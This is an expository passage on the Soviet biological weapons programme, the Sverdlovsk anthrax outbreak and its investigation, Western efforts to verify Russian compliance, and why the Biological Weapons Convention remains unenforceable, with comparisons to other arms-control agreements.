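President Nixon had ended the American programme in November 1969. Britain, which had also given up its biological weapons, proposed a separate treaty to ban them, and Moscow opposed the idea until 1971. American and Soviet negotiators settled the final text, leaving out the British draft's ban on research and its system of on-site inspection. The Soviet programme became illegal in March 1975, when the treaty entered into force.

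### A weapons programme inside a civilian industry

The programme had four main parts. Three belonged to the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, and the fourth was Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation the government set up in 1973. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, plus a military test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight plants were standby factories, which could start producing weapons if the government expected a major war with the United States. An inspector who visited one in peacetime might have found no weapons.

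Biopreparat secretly answered to the 15th Directorate of the General Staff (Zilinskas 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*). The Soviet Union already had a large industry that used microbes to make medicines and food supplements, which gave Biopreparat a ready cover story. The defence ministry's own institutes could claim to be working on protection against biological attack, which the BWC permits. The standard history of the programme is Leitenberg and Zilinskas (2012).

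David Kelly, a British government weapons expert who took part in the later visits to Russia, describes Biopreparat as peripheral to the programme in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002). In his account, it provided expertise and a respectable front, and passed technology to the military. Outsiders have nevertheless learned far more about Biopreparat than about the military institutes, because the two most important defectors both worked at Biopreparat.

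The personnel records remain secret, so estimates of the programme's size depend heavily on former insiders. Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat who defected in 1992, put the total at about 60,000 people, roughly half of them in Biopreparat. He was well placed to count Biopreparat's staff but less so the army's. A review quoted on the bookseller Abbey's page for *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* gives a figure of up to 65,000 for the years 1928 to 1992, but it is unclear whether that many people worked in the programme at one time. Any total also depends on whether it includes guards, cleaners and people who spent part of their time on civilian products.

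### Why the Soviet leaders did it

Zilinskas gives two men most of the credit for the expansion. One was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body. Soviet biology had fallen far behind Western biology because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics. Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up and saw that the armed forces were the best way to get it. He supposedly said that party leaders would refuse to pay for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas cannot confirm the remark, but most of the former weapons scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed agreed that Ovchinnikov was the programme's most influential advocate.

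The other was General Yefim Smirnov, who had run the military's biological work since the 1950s. Some officials in the defence ministry thought this work had produced little and that nuclear weapons had made it pointless. Smirnov could now answer them by pointing to genetic engineering.

The two ambitious men who wanted the programme needed their superiors to agree. Zilinskas suggests that the generals did so because they feared falling behind American technology and worried about a war with China after border clashes in 1969. Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, was pursuing better relations with Washington and may have wanted to show hardliners that he was still building up Soviet power. The leadership also had good reason to think it could keep the programme secret.

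The historian Anthony Rimmington emphasises the programme's older roots in *Stalin's Secret Weapon* (2018), which describes an early network of institutes and test sites much larger than historians had realised. By 1972 the programme had existed for more than 40 years, and its staff and patrons had careers to protect.

Many people inside the programme also believed that the United States was cheating. The Americans had destroyed their stocks in front of journalists and begun converting their laboratories to cancer research. But when the Soviet health minister visited one of the converted sites in August 1972, he complained that his tour was superficial. Former Soviet weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that KGB officers had briefed them all that the Americans were still developing biological weapons. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence knew this was false.

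American officials had helped create this belief. From 1965, the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological weapons. Even after Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to suggest that the United States was secretly continuing its biological programme. The White House and the CIA learned of the operation only in early 1971, and it ended by the middle of that year.

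Leitenberg and Zilinskas's judgments of the effect are hard to reconcile. Their history suggests that the false stories may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax, according to *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012). Two years later, Leitenberg concluded from his interviews that the operation had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. The stories might have influenced the anthrax work without causing the whole programme. Leitenberg adds that the Central Committee papers available to researchers never mention the operation, but those papers date from 1986 to 1992, so they are weak evidence about a decision made in 1971.

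None of the scientists Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had been senior enough to see how the leadership made its decision, and the documents that might explain it are still classified. There is therefore much better evidence that Soviet scientists heard that the Americans were cheating than that this persuaded Brezhnev.

### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April and May 1979, an anthrax epidemic killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow. According to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, the army did not explain the outbreak even to local health authorities, who might have saved more lives if they had known the cause. News of the accident reached the outside world that autumn.

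Soviet journals published the official explanation in 1980, reporting that anthrax had broken out among livestock south of the city and that people had caught it by eating contaminated meat or handling sick animals. The story was believable because the region had a long history of animal anthrax and some livestock really had died. During the epidemic, the authorities had also acted as if meat were the cause, putting up posters that warned about uninspected meat and burning meat they confiscated at checkpoints on roads into the city.

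American officials blamed an accident at Compound 19, a military microbiology facility in Sverdlovsk. The dispute lasted more than a decade because no independent scientist could visit the city. Another accusation damaged American credibility. In 1981 the Reagan administration charged the Soviet Union and its allies with using a toxin weapon, "yellow rain", in Southeast Asia. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, and other scientists found that the supposed toxin was bee droppings.

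Meselson had been asking to investigate Sverdlovsk too. In 1988 two Soviet physicians came to the United States and described 96 cases, which they attributed to eating meat or touching infected animals. Meselson and several colleagues thought the account plausible but wanted more evidence. From 1990, as censorship weakened, Russian newspapers published interviews with Sverdlovsk doctors who doubted the official story.

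Meselson's team reached the city in June 1992 and returned the following year. *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (Meselson, 1993) described the findings of Russian pathologists who had carried out autopsies in 1979. The autopsies indicated that the victims had inhaled the anthrax, which contaminated meat could not easily explain, but they did not show where it had come from.

In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) set out to find the source of the outbreak. Because the KGB had confiscated the hospital records, they had to reconstruct the epidemic from other evidence. They compared gravestones, pathologists' notes and surviving hospital lists with a list of 68 dead that officials had compiled from KGB files and the Russian government had used to compensate families. The sociologist Jeanne Guillemin led interviews with survivors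 and with relatives and friends of the dead to learn where each patient had lived and worked.

The team then mapped where 66 patients had probably been during the day in the first week of April. All but six were in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running south from Compound 19 to the edge of the city. Five reservists who neither lived nor regularly worked in the area helped to fix the date. They had attended classes at a neighbouring army base, starting on Monday, April 2, and had gone home each evening.

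According to weather records from the city's airport, April 2 was the only day between the reservists' arrival and the first recorded illnesses when the wind blew along the line of cases. It rarely blew that way during the rest of the month. Livestock had also died in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

Meselson and colleagues concluded that anthrax had escaped into the air from Compound 19 that day. "This is definitive proof," Meselson said, according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax probe points to military lab*. The conclusion is persuasive because the sources were independent. Faulty memories might have put a few patients in the wrong place, but they could not have made the cases match both the wind direction and the locations of the dead animals.

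Meselson had definitive proof of the source, but not of a treaty violation. Officials at Compound 19 said they had been developing a vaccine, which the BWC would permit, and the pattern of illness could not show what the laboratory was for. Meselson and his colleagues wrote that they did not know what work the staff had been doing or what had caused the release. In May 1992, however, a Russian newspaper quoted President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, as saying that the KGB had admitted "our military developments were the cause."

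### The defectors

By the mid-1980s, British and American intelligence agencies had much information suggesting that the Soviet Union had begun an offensive programme after the BWC took effect. The US government formally raised the issue in a report to Congress in January 1984. But according to Kelly, top officials in London and Washington took little notice until Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in October 1989.

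Pasechnik had directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad (now St Petersburg), so he could describe from experience what satellites and intercepted messages had given only signs of. In March 1990 the British and American governments asked Moscow to end the programme. Over the next 16 months President George H. W. Bush, Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher and their senior officials raised it up to fifteen times.

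The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, repeatedly denied that the programme existed. Leitenberg says Politburo papers prove beyond doubt that he was lying. They show that the leadership had been discussing the programme under the name "Special Problems" since November 1986, and had considered destroying the stockpile while keeping everything else. But Soviet officers habitually lied to the Politburo, so Gorbachev may not have known all the details of the programme.

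At Gorbachev's invitation, British and American experts visited four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. The two sides had spent months negotiating the terms, which gave the hosts time to clean up the sites and prepare cover stories. At one institute, officials used a supposed quarantine to keep the visitors out of key laboratories. At another, technicians said they were working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute, the hosts said that test equipment was for agricultural projects.

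Soviet experts visited four American sites in return that December. They found the decaying remains of the programme that Nixon had ended, and claimed that the United States had kept it in reserve. Alibek, one of the visitors, wrote in his memoir, *Biohazard* (1999), that the trip convinced him the Americans had no offensive programme, contrary to what the KGB had always told him. After defecting in 1992, he confirmed that the Soviet side had deceived the British and American visitors in 1991. He also gave Western governments a broader view of Biopreparat than Pasechnik could.

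### Yeltsin's admission and the trilateral visits

The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. Early the next year, under American pressure, Yeltsin publicly admitted that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme. He promised to close it and dismiss the officers in charge. According to Leitenberg, Yeltsin seems to have thought a decree would be enough, but the officers kept their jobs.

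More defectors reported that work was continuing, and Britain and the United States pressed Russia again. In September 1992 the three governments announced what became known as the Trilateral Agreement. Russia agreed to allow visits to any non-military biological site at any time, as long as commercial secrets were protected. Leitenberg says Russia also promised access to the defence ministry's laboratories, but the governments still had to settle the rules for those visits.

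The first test was an inquiry that Yeltsin ordered into Pasechnik's former institute. Russian academics were supposed to conduct it in November 1992 with British and American observers present, but Kelly writes that the observers asked the questions while the academics watched. The academics then concluded that the institute was doing nothing wrong.

British and American teams visited four more sites in October 1993 and January 1994. At three of them, they found evidence of military work since 1975, including large production facilities in hardened buildings and laboratories with more safety containment than their current work required. But the Russians defined each site by its legal boundaries, so the teams could see neighbouring buildings only if they gave up a visit elsewhere. In April 1994 the British government told Parliament that its experts had visited five Russian sites, all non-military,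 with American colleagues since the agreement (Hansard 1994).

Russia also insisted on inspecting its accusers. In February 1994 Russian teams visited two American sites owned by the drug company Pfizer. Pfizer was worried about its trade secrets and let them in only after Vice President Al Gore intervened. The visits alarmed the American drug industry, whose opposition later helped lead the United States to reject a plan to add inspections to the BWC.

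The governments then negotiated rules that limited each visit to two days. Britain and the United States gave a confidential account of their past programmes in April 1994. Russia gave its account that October, but the account fell far short of what the other two governments expected. Russia never opened its military laboratories, and the last meeting took place in 1995.

Leitenberg says the Russian negotiators deliberately made the talks fail. Kelly also holds Russia mainly responsible, but he thinks the agreement was too ambitious and that all three governments lost the will to continue. Demands for equal treatment had turned an investigation of one country into a negotiation among three. The visits had confirmed much of what Pasechnik said but had not produced what Kelly calls a "smoking gun".

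The table separates what Western governments and scientists suspected at each stage from what they knew and what they could prove in public.

| Date | Suspected | Known | Provable in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Anthrax had escaped from a military weapons site | People had died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk | An outbreak, which Soviet journals acknowledged |
| Mid-1980s | An offensive programme had begun after 1975 | Many activities looked suspicious | No breach of the BWC |
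| 1990–1991 | The military institutes were central to the programme | Biopreparat was a front, according to Pasechnik and evidence from the visits | Little, because Gorbachev denied it and the visit reports were secret |
| 1992–1994 | Military work was continuing under Yeltsin | How Biopreparat had worked, from two senior defectors | The Soviet Union had broken the BWC, and the Sverdlovsk anthrax had come from Compound 19 |
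| 2025 | The programme never ended | Russia was renovating a former weapons institute | Gaps in Russia's declarations, but not a current weapons programme |

### What Russia still has not disclosed

Foreign aid programmes helped convert the Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites to civilian work. They also gave outsiders enough access to be fairly confident about what those sites were doing. The three main military laboratories stayed closed to outsiders. In 2014 Leitenberg wrote that there was no way of knowing whether they were still working on weapons.

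The US government is more certain. In its arms control compliance report, the U.S. State Department (2025) assesses that Russia maintains an offensive biological weapons programme and that the Soviet programme was "absorbed, not dismantled". The department cites expensive renovations at a military institute near Moscow that once worked on viral weapons. It also says that Russia has never mentioned its military sites in its yearly BWC declarations and has consistently reported "nothing new to declare" about its biodefence research.

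This is strong evidence of secrecy but weaker evidence of weapons, because a government might also renovate an old institute for defensive research. American officials may have better evidence that they cannot publish, as they did in the 1980s, so readers of the public report have to trust their judgment.

Russia has withdrawn its earlier admission. According to Zilinskas, its official position since Vladimir Putin came to power has been that the Soviet Union did only defensive research. The State Department says Russian law makes it a crime to disclose information about the Soviet programme. Russia has never fully accounted for what the programme achieved, what happened to its collections of microbes, or what staff at Compound 19 were doing in 1979.

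Outsiders also still depend on Moscow for information about accidents. In October 2026 an employee at a Siberian plague research institute died, and official accounts conflicted, according to the Atlantic Council's *Five things to know about the death at Russia's anti-plague laboratory* (2026). Knox (2026) reported in *State Department requests additional information from Moscow on plague* that the State Department had formally asked Moscow for more information. Russia had provided little, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *U.S. Escalates Pressure On Russia Over Siberia Lab Death* (2026). The American complaint concerns Russia's duty to share health information, and the death is not evidence of weapons work.

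### Why the concealment worked

The Soviet programme was hard to expose because its laboratories could have served peaceful purposes, which Kelly says was true of every site the British and American teams visited in Russia. Visitors could see that a building was too large or too secure for its stated use, but their hosts could always offer another explanation. Without Pasechnik's information, the visitors would not have known which explanations to doubt.

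Secrecy inside the programme limited what any defector could reveal. Because the treaty was about to make biological weapons illegal, the government classified them more highly than nuclear ones. Access required a special clearance that few officials had, and even Biopreparat's managers did not know how the leadership made its decisions. In the early 1990s, American researchers interviewed senior Soviet military planners for a two-volume study of nuclear and conventional strategy. Zilinskas notes that the words "biology" and "biological" never appear in it.

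Soviet censors and the KGB stopped doctors and bereaved families in Sverdlovsk from exposing the accident for a decade. In a more open country, they might have exposed it within weeks. Many people, including the pathologists who had examined the dead, knew part of the truth but had no safe way to publish it.

Western governments had no right to inspect, so they had to ask permission and then bargain over the terms. A right to inspect at short notice would have left less time to hide evidence, but the inspections might still not have been conclusive. Kelly, who had seen the sites, doubted in 2002 that any existing inspection procedure could determine whether Russia had given up biological weapons for good.

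Western governments also hesitated to press the charge. Bush and Thatcher confronted Gorbachev in private in 1990 and 1991, but they needed his cooperation on German reunification and nuclear arms and feared that hardliners would replace him. Under Yeltsin, biological weapons competed for attention with other disputes that looked easier to resolve. The trilateral process ended with an April 1996 letter from the Russian foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, to the American secretary of state, Warren Christopher, who never replied.

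## Why the Biological Weapons Convention cannot be enforced, and what it achieved anyway

While the trilateral visits to Russia were breaking down, the wider membership of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) was negotiating to add inspections to the treaty. Those negotiations collapsed in 2001, and a new attempt reached its last scheduled week in December 2026. Members that suspect cheating still have only the treaty's two complaint procedures.

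### Complaints under Articles V and VI

Article V commits members to consult one another and cooperate in solving any problem with the treaty, but it contains no procedure for doing so. Members therefore agreed at later review conferences, which they hold roughly every five years, that any member could call a formal meeting of all members, and two have done so.

In 1997, Cuba became the first country to request a formal consultation under the convention. It accused the United States of dropping a crop-eating insect on the island from an aircraft, and American officials replied that the pilot had only released smoke to make the plane visible. The diplomats who examined the evidence could not reach a definitive conclusion, citing the complexity of the subject and the time that had passed.

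Russia called the second meeting in 2022, a few months after it invaded Ukraine. It alleged that the United States was paying for military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. The United States and Ukraine answered that the laboratories monitored disease, with help from an American programme that had begun by securing former Soviet weapons sites. The meeting ended that September without an agreed finding. In October Russia complained at the UN General Assembly that it had not received "exhaustive answers", according to *Biological Weapons Convention: In the Crosshairs of Geopolitical Tensions*, in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs.

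Russia then turned to Article VI, which nobody had used in the treaty's 47 years in force. Under this article, a member may take a complaint to the Security Council, and all members must cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. Russia proposed that a commission of the Council's 15 members investigate its complaint. On November 2, 2022, only Russia and China voted for the proposal. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. It needed nine votes, so it would have failed even if those three countries had no veto.

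Few governments believed the allegation, so the Council may well have reached the right result. But the same three vetoes would have blocked an investigation if the charge had been true and widely believed, and Russia can block any inquiry into its own laboratories. The lack of inspectors also hurt the United States and Ukraine. They could deny the charge and hand over documents, but no trusted body could clear them by visiting the laboratories on behalf of the convention's members.

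The UN Secretary-General can separately investigate the alleged use of chemical or biological weapons without the Security Council's consent. This power does not cover developing or stockpiling them, so it would not have allowed an investigation of Biopreparat. Governments are now arguing about this power too. In October 2026 Russia and 17 other countries asked the Secretary-General to review how it works, according to *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

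### The experts' study and the failed protocol

In 1991, as evidence of the Soviet programme accumulated, BWC members asked a group of government experts whether verification was scientifically and technically possible. The group, known as VEREX, met four times in 1992 and 1993 and assessed 21 possible measures. Governments could carry out some of these from a distance, by reading scientific publications, tracking trade in equipment or studying satellite images. Others required visits, in which inspectors might interview staff, audit records, examine equipment or take samples.

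The experts considered what each measure could reveal, what it would cost and what secrets it might expose. They found that no single measure could settle whether a state was complying, but thought that some would work better together. Inspectors could, for example, compare a site's declaration with its records and equipment. The final report concluded that the measures could be useful "to varying degrees" in building confidence. Supporters of inspections took this as permission to go ahead, although it did not mean that inspectors would catch a state determined to cheat.

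Members began negotiating a legally binding protocol in 1995. By March 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had put together a compromise text of about 200 pages. The text would have required members to declare their biodefence programmes, their high-containment laboratories and certain production plants. A new international organisation would have visited declared sites chosen at random, and made further visits to clear up doubts about a declaration. It could also have investigated a suspected site if one member accused another of a breach.

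On July 25, 2001, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the protocol and said that no redrafting would make it acceptable. He argued that it would neither help anyone verify compliance nor deter countries that wanted biological weapons, because far too many sites could support a weapons programme for members to declare them all. He also said that it would put the secrets of American biodefence and companies at risk, and Washington feared that it would weaken controls on exports to suspect countries.

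The same visits could be too weak to catch a cheat and too intrusive for an honest host, though critics found this odd. An inspector at a drug company may learn how it makes a profitable product but nothing about what the government is doing in a military laboratory elsewhere. Vaynman and Volpe's "dead zone" describes the same problem in general terms. Mahley's argument was weaker on deterrence, because officials running a programme on the Soviet scale, with dozens of sites, would have found it much harder to keep their accounts consistent under regular visits than those running a small one.

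The American rejection ended the talks, but other countries had also made agreement difficult. Russia wanted lists of agents and threshold quantities, which might have narrowed the general purpose criterion, under which legality depends on purpose. Iran and several developing countries wanted exporters to relax their controls in return for accepting inspections. After the United States refused, none of these countries had to reveal whether they would have signed. On the last day of that year's review conference, the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate. Members suspended the conference for a year, and the group never met again.

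### Unchecked declarations and a very small office

After the protocol failed, the confidence-building measures remained the treaty's main source of information. The yearly forms cover high-containment laboratories, biodefence research, unusual outbreaks of disease, vaccine plants and past weapons programmes. In most years until the early 2020s, fewer than half the members filled them in, and many of those that did let only other governments read them.

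A government that lies in its declarations runs little risk, because nobody is responsible for checking them. The Soviet Union submitted declarations from the first year, 1987, while running a secret biological weapons programme. Even so, a false or incomplete declaration gives critics something specific to challenge. The American complaint that Russia has never listed its military sites, for example, would have no basis if Russia had not agreed to make declarations.

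In 2006 members created the Implementation Support Unit, which organises meetings, collects members' declarations and helps governments write national laws. The 2022 review conference added one post to its staff of three. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out in *The Precipice* (2020) that the treaty's annual budget was smaller than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. More money would help the unit do this work, but even a larger staff would not have found Biopreparat, because the unit has no authority to judge whether declarations are true.

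### The working group and the American proposal

At the 2022 review conference, members put verification back on the agenda after 21 years. They created a working group to consider it along with six other topics, including scientific advice, declarations and help for developing countries. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* describes a schedule of 60 days of meetings, starting in March 2023. The group decides by consensus, so any member can block its decisions.

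President Trump gave the talks an unexpected boost in September 2025 when he told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". American officials had been unenthusiastic about verification since 2001. Russia called Trump's idea "brilliant". In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) reported that no expert thought AI could solve the verification problem by itself, and urged member states to respond to the American show of political support and worry less about the technology.

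Little followed. The disarmament researcher Jean Pascal Zanders reports in The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* that the White House published no plan and that the American delegation brought no working paper to the December 2025 meetings in Geneva. Instead, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno suggested at a lunchtime event that AI could help governments fill in their declarations, flag worrying research and screen DNA orders. He mentioned verification only in the final paragraph of his speech and did not connect it with AI. Zanders concluded that the system had never been a concrete idea.

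Software that reads publications, trade records and satellite images would make some of VEREX's long-distance measures much cheaper, and it might find discrepancies that overworked officials would miss. But it could not get inspectors into a closed military laboratory, and a government could reject its findings as easily as an inspector's.

The working group missed its own deadline that December. According to CBW Events' *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (2026), when the group met again in February 2026, the Russian delegation called the discussion only a "first reading" of the text, and the chairman, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, firmly rejected that description. By August most of the text was ready, but the remaining disputes were old and difficult. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of daily reports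 by Richard Guthrie, gives the best account of them.

The draft would set up another working group to discuss a verification system, not create one. The group could propose legally binding measures. The United States questioned the words "legally-binding", and India wanted any arrangement to apply equally to every member. Russia pressed its proposal that countries declare their military laboratories abroad, which would mostly affect the United States.

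Members also disagreed about trade. Importing countries want to be able to challenge a refusal to sell them biological equipment or materials, while exporters insist on deciding for themselves what might contribute to a weapon. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* lists this among the issues that remained deeply contested. The dispute has little to do with detecting violations, but a country that wants easier access to technology can hold up verification until it gets that access.

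Guthrie names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected to the general direction of recent talks. The United States stood alone on some narrower points, such as whether donors outside the BWC, like the European Union, may pay for cooperation projects. When the United States and Iran both asked for more time to study a compromise on declarations, Meyer remarked that these meetings were funny because the two countries could agree.

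By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 percent of the report's text. But each paragraph is provisional until members accept the whole document, and they still had to settle, among other things, how far the new bodies should themselves depend on consensus. Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini, who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without a deal the process "risks imploding".

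The final session opened on December 7, 2026, and was due to end on December 11. Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to agree on the report that week, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. Any recommendations would go to a review conference in 2027. Meyer had warned in August that if a proposal only began another process, members might have to wait until the following conference, in 2032, to carry it out.

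### Which obstacles are technical

Even if every government wanted to verify the BWC, inspectors would have trouble finding a small laboratory that a few people had hidden, and they would have to judge what a permitted building was for. Fluegel reports that some BWC experts believe this dual-use problem may make true verification impossible.

Inspectors with enough time and access can uncover a hidden weapons programme. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave UN inspectors broad rights to search Iraq. They found that the country had imported far more of certain laboratory supplies than its hospitals could have used, and in July 1995, after four years of pressure, Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive biological programme. Iraq had concealed the programme for years, even though it was a defeated country under sanctions and the inspectors had powers that no state would grant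 voluntarily. The case suggests that a large programme leaves inconsistencies that accountants and interviewers can find, but that a short, unintrusive visit would probably miss them.

Even with a perfect detector of biological weapons, governments would have to agree to its use, and some would refuse in order to protect biodefence work or trade secrets. If the detector found a weapons programme in Russia, Russia could veto any Security Council response. Other governments could impose their own sanctions, but they would weigh that against whatever else they wanted from Moscow, as Bush and Thatcher did in 1990.

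Better technology can therefore help with verification, but enforcement is almost entirely a political problem. The BWC is usually described as unverifiable, which obscures this difference. It also understates governments' responsibility, because they have never tried the measures that their own experts thought might be useful in combination.

### The case for an unenforced ban

Guthrie argues that biological weapons spread less widely than many commentators had feared, that the BWC deserves much of the credit, and that the treaty's weaknesses distract from this "underlying success". No government today openly claims a right to have biological weapons. India and Pakistan proudly announced their nuclear tests in 1998, but every state caught with a biological programme has denied it, called it defensive or blamed a previous government. Russia's complaint in 2022 relied on the same norm against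 these weapons, since accusing a country of making them is useful propaganda only if nearly everyone thinks making them is disgraceful.

The convention is still gaining members. The research institute SIPRI counts 190, including Comoros and Kiribati, which joined in 2025. This growth is weak evidence of restraint, because a small island state with no biological weapons gives up nothing by promising not to make them.

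The treaty has also had more concrete effects. Article IV obliges members to forbid biological weapons within their own territory, which gives police and prosecutors a basis for acting against individuals. The BWC also gave Britain and the United States grounds to confront Moscow in 1990 over the Soviet programme, and Yeltsin later promised to end the violation. Without the treaty, the programme would have been legal, because the Geneva Protocol banned only the use of biological weapons.

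A ban also leads governments that continue weapons work to hide it, which slows the work down if Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right about secrecy. This would happen even without inspectors, as long as the government fears exposure.

### The case that it protected the cheat

The opposing view is that an unverified ban disarms the states that comply while helping others hide their weapons programmes. The Soviet Union is the main example. South Africa, a BWC member since 1975, also worked secretly on biological weapons in the 1980s under its apartheid government. Iraq signed the treaty in 1972 but had not ratified it when it built its weapons. In its 2025 compliance report, the State Department accuses Russia and North Korea of having offensive programmes and raises concerns about China and Iran.

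The claim that the treaty disarms honest states is the weaker half of this argument. Britain and the United States had given up their biological weapons before the BWC existed, so they lost nothing they still wanted by joining. Both also kept nuclear weapons, which they could use to deter a biological attack. A country with a hostile neighbour and neither kind of weapon would have more reason to complain.

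The claim that the treaty sheltered the Soviet program has some merit, but it is easy to exaggerate. The civilian pharmaceutical industry would have hidden the Soviet factories even if the Soviet Union hadn't signed. The treaty may have reassured Western leaders, who took little notice of suspicious evidence until Pasechnik defected in 1989. They might have watched a rival that hadn't signed more closely. But they also had other reasons to ignore the problem, including weak evidence and the much greater danger of nuclear war.

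Several dozen countries have had the scientists and factories to attempt a biological weapon, but intelligence agencies suspect only a handful of having done so since 1975. Supporters of the Biological Weapons Convention credit the norm against such weapons, while a sceptic can argue that the weapons' own drawbacks put countries off. Neither side can prove its case, because no one can observe what countries would have done without the convention.

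### Did governments give up anything they wanted?

On November 25, 1969, President Nixon unconditionally renounced biological weapons and limited American work on them to defence, without asking the Soviet Union for anything in return. Three months later he extended the decision to toxins.

The standard account of Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons is Jonathan Tucker's *A Farewell to Germs* (2002). Nixon's officials had reviewed the programme and found little military use for it. The weapons acted slowly and depended on the weather, so commanders could not count on them in battle, and nuclear weapons already deterred the worst attacks. William Safire, one of Nixon's speechwriters, recalled asking whether the country should keep a few biological weapons as a deterrent. Nixon replied that if anyone used germs against the United States, "we'll nuke 'em." Giving up biological weapons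 was also likely to bring good publicity while the use of herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam was drawing protests.

This explains why Washington accepted a treaty without inspections. If the other side cheated, it would gain a weapon that American officials considered nearly useless, and the United States would still have its nuclear arsenal. *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, from the Washington policy institute CEPA, also attributes the absence of biological warfare to the weapons' unpredictability and the danger that they will infect the attacker. It goes too far in saying that nobody has used them beyond a couple of small attacks, since the Japanese army used them in China before and during the Second World War. Japan's attacks came before the BWC, but the Geneva Protocol had already set down a norm against using disease in war, and it did not stop them.

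The first weakness of the low-value explanation is that some American advisers wanted the renunciation because they feared biological weapons might work too well. Meselson, who later investigated the Sverdlovsk outbreak, argued that the United States had nothing to gain by developing a cheap weapon of mass destruction that poorer countries could copy. On this reasoning, the weapons had little value for a country with thousands of nuclear warheads but might have had a great deal for others, so a superpower had a selfish interest in making them taboo.

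The other difficulty is that the Soviet Union, which had the same nuclear deterrent and could read the same science, chose to expand its biological weapons programme. If these weapons were plainly useless, Soviet leaders devoted two decades and the labour of tens of thousands of people to them for nothing. Zilinskas's account of Ovchinnikov and Smirnov shows how ambitious scientists and officers can persuade a government to value a weapon that generals elsewhere have dismissed. Governments act on their beliefs about a weapon's value, and those beliefs can be wrong or can serve somebody's career.

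The explanation that biological weapons had little value therefore fits the American and British decisions well and the Soviet one poorly. The norm against the weapons probably had the most effect on countries between these extremes, which could build them and were somewhat tempted to, but not enough to risk disgrace. Restraining those countries was a real achievement, though a much smaller one than persuading two superpowers to give up something they both wanted would have been.

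### When agreements last without strong checks

Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* compares attempts at arms control, from papal bans on the crossbow to modern missile treaties, and attributes their results to desirability and feasibility. Desirability depends on how useful a weapon seems to armed forces compared with how horrible it seems. Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether states can keep to it and check that others do, and how many states have to take part.

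Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical ones, yet governments have outlawed chemical weapons and kept nuclear ones. Lamberth and Scharre attribute this to the greater military value of nuclear weapons, and conclude that arms control succeeds most often for weapons that are "not especially valuable". Their conclusion supports the sceptical reading of the BWC.

They find that a treaty's legal status makes little difference. The Missile Technology Control Regime, under which suppliers limit missile exports, is not legally binding but has had some success. States broke the binding rules on poison gas in the First World War. States comply mainly because of reciprocity, the fear that a rival will respond in kind. They cite a study by James Morrow of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, which found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

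Formal inspections are also less common outside nuclear arms control. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), only two major post-war non-nuclear agreements have required verification: the Chemical Weapons Convention and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe that its parties have since abandoned. Many other agreements had no inspectors because members could detect breaches in other ways. The table compares the BWC with several of these agreements from Lamberth and Scharre's survey.

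| Agreement | How others could notice a breach | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Satellites and other national intelligence | Both superpowers largely complied; the United States left the second treaty in 2002 |
| Bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions | Reports on destroyed stockpiles, and the casualties of any use | Most members complied, but several European states have recently withdrawn |
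| Ban on blinding lasers | Injured soldiers | No known use in war |
| BWC | Defectors, accidents and luck | A vast Soviet programme ran for as long as the Soviet state did |

The withdrawals from the mine ban support Lamberth and Scharre's emphasis on military value. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided in 2025 to leave the ban because they thought they might need mines against a Russian invasion. Mines had become more useful to these countries, though they were no less horrible and the ban was no harder to verify than before.

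Reciprocity also explains why the BWC has worked better against use than against development. A government that used a biological weapon in war would expect its enemy to notice and retaliate, perhaps with something worse, but rivals cannot respond to a secret development program they don't know about. Lamberth and Scharre observe that states have relied on formal verification particularly for weapons that rivals can build in secret, such as nuclear and chemical ones. Biological weapons can also be built in secret, but the BWC, unlike the nuclear and chemical agreements, has no formal verification.

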